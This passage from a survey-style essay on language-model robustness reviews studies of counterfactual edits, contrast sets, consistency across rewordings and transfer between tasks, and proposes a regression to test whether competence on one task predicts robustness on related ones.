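| 1,700 of each | 83.7%, 87.3% | 88.5%, 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1%, 54.3% | 90.2%, 86.1% |

The word-counting model had associated "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. Workers didn't change such words, so in the combined data each word appears with both verdicts and no longer predicts either. Training BERT on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews also raised its accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

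These gains did not carry over well to judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited examples was no more useful than training on a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to edits that change only some of the features that determine the answer. Suppose a picture caption says two children are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children are eating something" follows from the caption, but it no longer does if an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". If every edit changes the verb, the other words appear equally often with both answers, so the model learns to ignore them. It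 will then miss an edit that changes "two" to "three".

They prove a version of this for a linear model, using artificial data like that of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Let $s$ be the share of the causal features' total squared strength that belongs to the features the editors change. When the causal and spurious features are equally informative in training, and the spurious ones become useless in the test, training on the edits is worse than training without them if

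$$s < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77.$$

Experiments with RoBERTa show the same pattern. Each row of the table used 1,400 training examples, and each column tests one type of edit:

| Edits in the training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

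Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on the others. More varied edits helped, but in the full collection workers used "not" to create contradictions so often that models learned to associate the word with contradiction. On sentences that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% with edited training data and 57.5% without.

A contrast set therefore measures competence only for the properties its editors changed. A RoBERTa model trained on insertions would look competent on a contrast set made of insertions, but would be a poor choice for a second task that depends on negation.

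### Wording, numbers and operations

In arithmetic word problems, researchers can list everything that determines the answer. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, split each problem into its numbers $N$, the operations $O$ that it calls for, and the rest of its wording $S$. The correct result is $G = f_O(N)$. In their causal graph, the numbers and operations should affect a model's answer $R$ only by changing $G$, and $S$ should not affect it at all. They test this with pairs of problems:

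| What changes | First problem | Second problem | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, but not the result | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | Stays at 130 |
| Numbers and result | 87 sweets shared among 29 friends | 35 sweets shared among 5 friends | 3, then 7 |
| Story, but not the operation | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 17 friends on a ride that costs 6 tickets each | Stays at 102 |
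| Story and operation | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 | 17, then 29 |

The *direct effect* is how often the model's answer changes when the correct result does not. The *total effect* is how often it changes when the correct result does:

$$\text{DCE} = \Pr(R \neq R' \mid G = G'), \qquad \text{TCE} = \Pr(R \neq R' \mid G \neq G').$$

Stability is $1 - \text{DCE}$ and sensitivity is $\text{TCE}$. The gap between $\text{TCE}$ and $\text{DCE}$ is 100 points for a fully competent model and zero for a model that always or never changes its answer.

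Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT models and four from the LLaMA family on problems with two numbers:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, two smallest versions | Little response to any change |
| GPT-2 medium to GPT-Neo 2.7B | Similar response whether or not the correct result changed |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Gap of 5.2 points for numbers |
| LLaMA 7B | Gap of 9.0 points for numbers |
| Alpaca (LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions) | Gap of 9.5 points for numbers |
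| GPT-3 Davinci-003 | Gap of 84 points for numbers and 76 for the story |

Alpaca's answers changed less often than LLaMA's when they should have stayed the same, but also less often when they should have changed. The gap between these two rates was only half a point larger for Alpaca than for LLaMA, so measuring stability alone would overstate the improvement.

Davinci-003 did far better than the other models in the table, but its success did not extend to problems with three numbers. When the numbers changed but the correct result didn't, its answer changed 87% of the time, up from 17% with two numbers. Its gap on the longer problems can therefore be at most 13 points. Both kinds of problem depend on the same kinds of causal property, so this result suggests that competence on one task may not predict robustness on a harder one.

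The study also correlates these effects with accuracy across problem templates. It measures the effects as changes in the probability of the correct result, and counts an answer as right if it was among the model's top ten. Accuracy correlated with the total effects of numbers (0.24) and text (0.49), and negatively with their direct effects (−0.26 and −0.36). More accurate models were thus somewhat more sensitive and more stable, but accuracy was a weak substitute for measuring either.

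### Paired edits on newer models

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave 50 programming problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one condition, they deleted words from each problem in up to ten steps, removing a tenth of the remaining words each time. In another, they reversed the task, for example by changing "max" to "min". They ran every program on the tests for the original problem, so a program that still passed after a reversal had solved the original problem instead of the reversed one.

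When the prompt kept the function's descriptive name, 85% of programs passed despite the deletions, and 46% still passed the old tests after a reversal. The other 54% didn't all adapt to the new task, since some were probably just wrong, as models were on 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. The name may also have misled the models, because a request for a minimum contradicts a name that mentions a maximum. With a neutral name, the share that passed the old tests after a reversal fell to 34%, and the median pass rate under deletion fell to 65%. The descriptive name had therefore made the models more stable under deletion and less sensitive to reversal, as we would expect if they recognised a familiar problem and reproduced its solution.

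*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) combines six kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as paraphrases and misspellings, with questions that have no answer. These questions are a useful check because a model may answer a familiar problem even when an edit has made it unanswerable.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026. On Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews, the models averaged 92% to 95% accuracy across positive and negative reviews. The share of pairs in which a model classified both reviews correctly was within 0.8 percentage points of what independent errors would produce, so measuring contrast consistency added almost no information beyond accuracy. None of the four showed the failure to switch answers that made the 2020 sentence-structure model so inconsistent.

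The result was different for hate speech. Wang and Song used sentence templates such as "I really can't stand [group] like you", filled in with seven groups. Under the test's definition, changing the group doesn't change whether the sentence is hateful.

| Model | Accuracy on the whole test | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% |
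| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% |

Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct answers on hateful and harmless sentences. The least accurate model was the most stable, and models within a point of each other in accuracy differed several-fold in stability. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The difference was 6.7 points when Hy4 was given a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic, but that change is within the margin of error.

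### Edits that change more than the meaning

An edited item may be harder than the original, in which case a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model ignored the edit. Gardner and colleagues tested this by answering at least 100 original items and their edited versions on each of four tests, with different people writing and answering the edits:

| Test | Drop for people | Drop for the model |
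|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.4 points | 9.6 points |
| PERSPECTRUM | 1.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Quoref | 6.8 points | 15.1 points |
| ROPES | 3.0 points | 15.2 points |

Extra difficulty could account for almost half of the model's drop on Quoref, but for very little on IMDB. The comparison with people isn't conclusive, because they were experts and an edit that is easy for them may be hard for a model.

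*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) controlled for the effect of editing by making two separate small edits to each of 279 competition maths problems. Both edits change the answer, but the original method still works after the simple edit and not after the hard one.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
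| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The best models handled simple edits almost as well as the originals, so editing alone did not confuse them. The hard edits also require more advanced mathematics, so models could fail them because the problems are harder or because they reuse memorised methods. To separate these explanations, the researchers read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to reusing a memorised method or assumption. In one problem, three of ten people at a round table give presentations, and the probability that the three are sitting in a row is 1/12. The edit also requires the second presenter to sit between the other two, which reduces the probability to 1/36, but Claude sometimes still answered 1/12.

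Counting how often a model repeats the old answer is a good way to make this distinction at scale. A model that finds the new question hard should make varied mistakes, while one that ignores the edit will keep giving the old answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this measure on school maths problems that a model could already solve without writing out its reasoning. After one number was changed, R1-Qwen-7B's answer matched the old one 31% of the time in English and 52% in Swahili. With written reasoning, these figures fell to 25% and 19%. The measure works poorly on yes/no questions, where any wrong answer to the edited question is the old answer.

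Edits can change style too. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time. A model could combine signs of editing with leftover traces of the original opinion, and so label an edited review with a gloomy tone as positive. Signs of editing alone wouldn't reveal the label, because workers edited equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

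Those traces can also make the new label doubtful. Wang and Song's four models all misjudged the same 170 reviews, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Almost half were negative reviews that workers had made positive, and the models' explanations cited remaining negativity or sarcasm. AI-generated edits can be doubtful too. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used some edits meant to break a paper's argument and others meant to leave it intact. Annotators who checked the edits meant to break the argument disagreed about 40% of the edits to conclusions and 33% of the edits to findings. An edit that fails to change the meaning as intended makes a model look less sensitive than it is, just as a faulty paraphrase makes it look less stable.

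## Evidence that compares robustness across tasks

No published study appears to test directly whether competence on one task predicts robustness on related tasks. Such a test would need both scores for the same models, and the only published competence scores are for BERT and RoBERTa. Several studies do compare robustness between tasks. Some train a model to be robust on one task and test it on another, while others check whether the same models, or the same tasks, are fragile each time.

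### Training on one task and testing on another

The evidence closest to an experiment concerns variable names. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) uses CLadder, a set of yes/no questions about causes and probabilities. In one question, a husband sets an alarm with probability 77%. The alarm rings with probability 76% if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't, and the question is whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. It rings with probability 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645, so the answer is "no". Replacing "husband" with $X_2$ and "alarm" with $X_3$ doesn't change the arithmetic, so the names are an environmental property.

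Yu fine-tuned models on the original and renamed versions of 1,500 CLadder questions. The fine-tuned models then answered questions from CRASS, which asks what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE, which asks for the cause or effect of an everyday event. The table shows how many points accuracy dropped with the renaming, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | CRASS, before and after | e-CARE, before and after |
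|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.0, 23.7 | 20.7, 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.4, 16.8 | 23.2, 22.4 |

The fix removed about a third of the loss on CRASS and less than a tenth of the loss on e-CARE. In a smaller test with Llama 3.1 8B, the fix transferred about equally well to both, reducing the loss from 40.5 to 31.3 points on CRASS and from 24.0 to 17.8 on e-CARE.

So robustness learned on one task can carry over to another, but it isn't clear that shared causal properties are the reason. The models may have got used to placeholders. The 14B model became less robust on CLadder itself when Yu used a different style of placeholder, such as VAR_A, which suggests part of what it learned was how to read one notation.

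The renaming may also be an unfair test on the other two sets. CLadder states all the probabilities, so a model can ignore what the variables stand for. To say what caused an everyday event, a model has to know what the event was. A placeholder that hides the event removes a causal property, and a competent model could reasonably change its answer.

Before the fine-tuning, robustness on CLadder poorly predicted robustness on CRASS. Renaming lowered six models' accuracy by at most 8 points on CLadder, but by 27 to 41 points on CRASS. The rank correlation between the two losses, calculated from Yu's published figures, was about 0.2 across the six models. But the models answered only 54% to 63% of the original CLadder questions correctly, which is close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose on that task.

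In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four models on many tasks instead of one, using 48 datasets, and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks outside the training set. Training on several wordings per dataset helped the small models most. Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B had less room to improve, and several of the methods slightly lowered its score on its worst wording. With every method, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of its performance.

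One of the methods explicitly penalizes a model for giving different outputs to different wordings. For both Llama models, it produced more consistent outputs on the training tasks than any other method. On the new tasks this advantage disappeared, and for Llama 3.2 1B its outputs were the least consistent among the methods that used several wordings. A model can therefore learn to be consistent on the tasks it was trained on without becoming more consistent in general. Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't check whether the gains were larger on test tasks that shared causal properties with the training tasks, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis.

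### Whether the same models are robust on every task

If robustness carries over between tasks, models that are robust on one task should tend to be robust on others. Karmakar and Chatterjee's *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) allows a rough check. It reports the *spread* of ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of five tests, meaning the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across four prompt variants. Model size predicted spread poorly, with rank correlations between −0.24 and 0.47 depending on the test.

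Across all ten models, the rank correlations between spreads on different tests range from 0.21 to 0.84, with a median of about 0.3. However, one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had the largest spread on every test, perhaps because it writes out its reasoning and the scoring rule searched for a short answer. The table does not include this model.

| | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge |
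|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNLI** (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.03 | | | |
| **AG News** (topic of a news item) | −0.04 | 0.26 | | |
| **ARC-Challenge** (school science) | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.35 | |
| **MMLU-Pro** (harder academic questions) | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The median is now close to zero. The only high correlation is between ARC-Challenge and SST-2, in which models judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive. These two tests have nothing obvious in common that would explain it, and with nine models and ten pairs of tests, a correlation this high would turn up by chance roughly one time in eight. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro look much more alike, since both are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, but their correlation is slightly negative. That result is weak evidence, though, because the five models Karmakar and Chatterjee studied most closely answered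 only 16% to 29% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which limits how far their accuracy could fall.

Models from the same family don't behave alike on every test. The two Qwen models were among the most robust on SST-2, with spreads of 3 and 10 points. But the smaller one had spreads of 40 points on MNLI and 61 on AG News, the second largest on both tests after DeepSeek's.

Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the type of rewrite. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of meaning-preserving change to six multiple-choice tests. Adding quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3's score by up to 16.5 points on average, while paraphrasing lowered it by 0.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, the corresponding drops were 0.8 and 5.7 points. A forecast from one task to another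 should therefore use the same kind of rewrite on both.

The same rewrite can do different damage on different tasks. When Romanou and colleagues added spaces inside words in the instructions for a programming task, models copied the spaces into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs failed even though their logic was often still right. A multiple-choice test can't reveal this problem because the model only has to pick a letter.

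In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared four model families on three tests with correct answers and three surveys of opinions or values. On average, 85% of a model's answers to a test question matched its most common answer, against 79% for survey questions. They conclude that robustness varies with the dataset and the kind of rewrite, so it isn't a single trait of a model. But they didn't test the interaction between model and dataset, so their results don't establish how much the ranking of models changes from one dataset to another.

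Models can also have the same invariances as one another. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, searched for synonym swaps and misspellings that barely changed one model's output, then tried the same changes on a second model. Their basic measure is

$$\Pr\big(m_2(x') = m_2(x) \;\big|\; m_1(x') = m_1(x)\big),$$

where $m_1$ is the first model, $m_2$ the second, and $x'$ the altered text. The two models don't have to agree on the answer. They found that large models share many of the invariances of smaller ones, but that only other large models share those of large models.

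This measure compares two models on one task, but it would be easy to adapt to the hypothesis, which is about one model on two tasks. An evaluator could take sentences that serve both tasks, find rewrites that leave the model's choice of "this" or "these" unchanged, and check how often those rewrites also leave its choice of verb unchanged. The comparison would need a baseline, because a model that is robust on both tasks for unrelated reasons would also score highly.

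### Whether the same tasks are fragile in every model

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. They also claim that robustness depends mainly on the task, not the model. If so, an evaluator predicting a model's robustness on task B should look at how hard B is. Other models' results on B would be more useful than this model's results on task A, which would add little.

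If the claim is correct, models would hardly differ in robustness on a given task, so the version of the hypothesis that compares models would have little variation to predict. In the version that compares tasks, a model would be robust on easy tasks and fragile on hard ones. It would then be similarly robust on related tasks only if they were similarly hard, whatever causal properties they shared.

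A study of damaged models supports part of this picture. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight models in seven ways, for example by adding noise to their parameters, removing layers or compressing them. They tested each model on 16 tasks as the damage increased and fitted the curve

$$c_m(d) \approx \exp\big(-n_m\, h(d)\big).$$

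Here $c_m(d)$ is the share of the model's original ability on measure $m$ (a task in a particular answer format) that remains after damage $d$. The severity $h(d)$ is the same for every measure, and $n_m$ describes how fragile each measure is.

The tasks failed in much the same order each time. The median correlation between the orders was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage to the same model, and ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 for different models under the same random damage. Fragility measured on other model families predicted a compressed model's accuracy on 12 held-out tasks with a median error of about 12 percentage points, compared with an error of about 20 points from assuming that every task declined equally. These forecasts required measuring the compressed model on four other tasks to estimate how severe the damage was.

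The best predictor of this order was the *answer margin*, the average lead of the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong one in the undamaged model. Accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of the seven models compared. This fits the earlier explanation of why models are less consistent on hard questions.

Damaging a model differs from rewording a question, so the result is only suggestive. The shared order also didn't transfer between models under one compression method, GPTQ, and it held less well for long answers such as code. The answer format mattered more than the task. Under random damage, writing an answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing one from a list, and writing it twice in a set template was 8 times as fragile.

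The spreads that Karmakar and Chatterjee published for rewording allow a rough split of the variance between task and model. With DeepSeek excluded, differences between tests account for 55% of the variance in spread. Differences between models account for 13%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The remaining 32% comes from particular combinations of model and test, such as the smaller Qwen's weakness on MNLI. Sampling error explains only a small part of that 32%, because each accuracy figure is based on 500 questions.

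This partly supports the claim by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, since the test matters far more than the model. But their claim leaves out the combinations of test and model, which account for nearly a third of the variance. To be useful, the hypothesis would have to explain this part of the variance by showing that a model's weak spots can be predicted from the causal properties it handles badly.

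### Similar disturbances inside the model

Another way to compare tasks is to look at what a rewrite does inside a model. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, introduced typing errors, scanning errors and similar noise into questions. At each layer $L$ they measured how far the noise moved the model's average state:

$$D(L) = 1 - \cos\big(\bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{clean}},\; \bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{noisy}}\big).$$

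The measure is zero if the two states point in the same direction. In some models the disturbance was largest in the early layers and faded, while in others it grew towards the output. For the two models tested on several tasks, Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the pattern of disturbance across layers was almost identical on GSM8K, MMLU and BBH (a collection of reasoning puzzles), with correlations above 0.95.

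The size of the disturbance doesn't track how many wrong answers a model gives, which limits its use for forecasts between tasks. With three further kinds of typing error on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B had a larger disturbance at the final layer (0.066 to 0.105) than Phi-3.5 (about 0.02). Yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right without the typos, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%.

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict which rewrites would turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. It used the answer margin on the original question, how much the rewrite changed the model's internal state at one layer, and how much that change grew by a later layer. On MMLU questions and types of rewrite left out of its training, the classifier scored 0.953 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and 0.910 for Gemma 4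 31B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen, this was better than using the margin alone, which scored 0.869.

The same classifier, without retraining, still ranked failures usefully on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. This is a real forecast from one task to another, though not the kind Davies and colleagues have in mind. The rule that small margins and growing disturbances lead to errors carries over to ReClor. But to apply it, an evaluator must run the model on both each question and its rewrite, and can then check directly whether the answer changed.

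Whether a rewrite caused an error depended heavily on the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues listed the options of each ReClor question in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. If reordering a question's options often removes the failure, it is hard to predict from another task which questions will fail.

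### What makes two tasks similar

The hypothesis is about tasks that share causal properties, but evaluators often group tasks in easier ways, which can produce different groups. Verb choice and category naming, for example, can share a topic but no causal property. Tasks can also share a format and little else. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on both SST-2 and AG News for all five of the models they studied most closely. SST-2 is about sentiment and AG News is about topics, but both tasks involve classifying a short text. The same change made little difference on the science and academic questions.

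Format can therefore make two tasks fragile to the same rewrite, but the models most affected on one task aren't necessarily the most affected on the other. Llama 3.2 3B lost the most on AG News and Mistral 7B lost the most on SST-2, and the rank correlation between the models' losses on the two tasks was only 0.1.

A third approach treats tasks as similar if training on one improves the other. Davies and colleagues suggested that knowing which properties a model relies on for each task could help people choose extra tasks to train on. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to infer the reverse, that two tasks rely on the same properties because training on one improves the other. The researchers fine-tuned nine models on one test in one language at a time, using four tests and 11 languages, then measured the change on every other combination of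 test and language.

Training on one test raised scores on the other tests in the same language by an average of 0.8 points, but lowered them by at least a point in 11% of cases. Training on TruthfulQA raised scores on the other tests the most, though TruthfulQA scores were also the most easily lowered by training on other tests. Scores on a multilingual version of MMLU rose a lot after training on other tests, but training on it barely raised scores on the others.

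A single similarity score can't describe gains in both directions. Gains also depend on how much room for improvement the second test has and on whether the model has already learned its format, so they could be larger in one direction than the other even between tasks with identical causal properties.

Overlap in causal properties can have a direction too. For a forecast from A to B, the relevant quantity is the share of B's causal properties that A also has:

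$$s_{AB} = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{|C_B|},$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the sets of causal properties of the two tasks. For example, choosing among "this", "these", "that" and "those" depends on distance as well as number, so the overlap is 1/2 from choosing verbs to that task and 1 in the other direction. This formula counts every property equally, which is crude if one of them decides most of the answers.

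The overlap also depends on which properties the person writing the list chooses. If "causal structure" is the only property, CLadder, CRASS and e-CARE all overlap completely. With a finer list, CLadder might have stated probabilities and counterfactuals, CRASS counterfactuals and everyday knowledge, and e-CARE only everyday knowledge. CLadder would then share half of its properties with CRASS and none with e-CARE.

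The finer list fits Yu's results for the two Qwen models well, since the fix carried over to CRASS but barely to e-CARE. However, it fits the Llama result poorly. Someone who chose the list after seeing the data could make almost any outcome look like a success, so a fair test requires choosing the list in advance.

### A regression that would test the hypothesis

To separate shared causal properties from general ability, a fair test would gather many models and many pairs of tasks, some related and some not, and fit

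$$R_{mB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Acc}_{mB} + \beta_2\,\bar{R}_{m} + \beta_3\,K_{mA} + \beta_4\,s_{AB} + \beta_5\,K_{mA}\,s_{AB} + \text{error}.$$

Here $R_{mB}$ is the consistency of model $m$ on task B, $\text{Acc}_{mB}$ is its accuracy on B, and $\bar{R}_m$ is its average consistency on tasks other than A and B. $K_{mA}$ is its competence on A, and $s_{AB}$ is the overlap in causal properties. The hypothesis predicts that $\beta_5$ is positive, meaning that competence on A better predicts consistency on B when the tasks share more properties. Competence and overlap also appear as separate terms so that their product doesn't pick up their individual effects.

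The table uses made-up percentages to show why the baselines matter. Suppose task A is choosing verbs, and the second task is either choosing "this" or "these", which shares grammatical number with A ($s = 1$), or naming categories, which shares nothing with A ($s = 0$).

| Model | Competence, verbs | Consistency elsewhere | "This" or "these": accuracy, consistency | Categories: accuracy, consistency |
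|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 56, 58 | 60, 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 62 | 60, 61 | 54, 58 |
| 3 | 55 | 68 | 72, 70 | 70, 69 |
| 4 | 65 | 74 | 70, 72 | 80, 77 |
| 5 | 70 | 80 | 84, 82 | 78, 79 |
| 6 | 80 | 84 | 86, 85 | 84, 84 |

The correlation of 0.97 between competence at verbs and consistency on "this" or "these" is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because competence at verbs also has a correlation of 0.95 with consistency on categories, and those two tasks share no causal property. In every row, consistency is exactly halfway between the model's accuracy on that task and its consistency elsewhere. The regression therefore gives $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.5$ and sets every other coefficient to zero, including $\beta_5$, so competence at verbs does not improve the prediction once the evaluator knows the two baselines.

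Now suppose the hypothesis is true, and each extra 10 points of competence at verbs adds 2 points of consistency on "this" or "these" and none on categories. The six consistency figures for "this" or "these" become 54, 59, 69, 73, 84 and 89. The raw correlation rises only from 0.97 to 0.98, while $\beta_5$ rises from 0 to 0.2. Readers of a study that reported only the correlation could hardly tell the two cases apart.

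The baseline tasks behind $\bar{R}_m$ should share no causal property with A. If they also depend on grammatical number, $\bar{R}_m$ will absorb part of the effect being tested. They should also use the same kinds of rewrite as B. Controlling for accuracy on B can cause a similar problem, because handling number well may make a model both more accurate and more consistent on B. With accuracy in the regression, $\beta_5$ measures what competence adds beyond accuracy. Fitting the regression without accuracy is also worthwhile, because Davies and colleagues state the hypothesis only as a correlation. A stricter version could add the average answer margin on B, since margins predicted failures well in the studies above.

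The measure of robustness matters too. Because consistency also rewards repeated wrong answers, it would be sensible to repeat the analysis using only questions that the model answers correctly in the original wording. Romanou and colleagues offer an alternative that separates difficulty from sensitivity to rewording. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance splits into

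$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{between wordings}},$$

where $D$ is the question and $P$ the wording. Their brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total. It was over a half for MMLU and GPQA, and lower for ARC-Challenge and three other tests.

Brittleness can mislead, however, because it is a share of the total variance. A model that gets every question right in 90% of wordings has a brittleness of 100%, because no question is harder than another and all the variance is between wordings. A model that always gets half the questions right, and gets the other half right in 50% of wordings, has a brittleness of only 67%. Yet the second model's answers switch between right and wrong more often, with a variance between wordings of 0.125, compared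 with 0.09 for the first. The variance between wordings would therefore be a better outcome for the regression than brittleness.

Existing datasets are too small in at least one respect. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers enough tasks (120, from 24 families) and enough types of paraphrase (26), but only five models. A study of a single pair of tasks would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, or about 30 models for a correlation of 0.5. Using many pairs of tasks would reduce the number, though models from the same family are too alike to count as independent. The study would also have to measure every model's competence with a better score than the current one.
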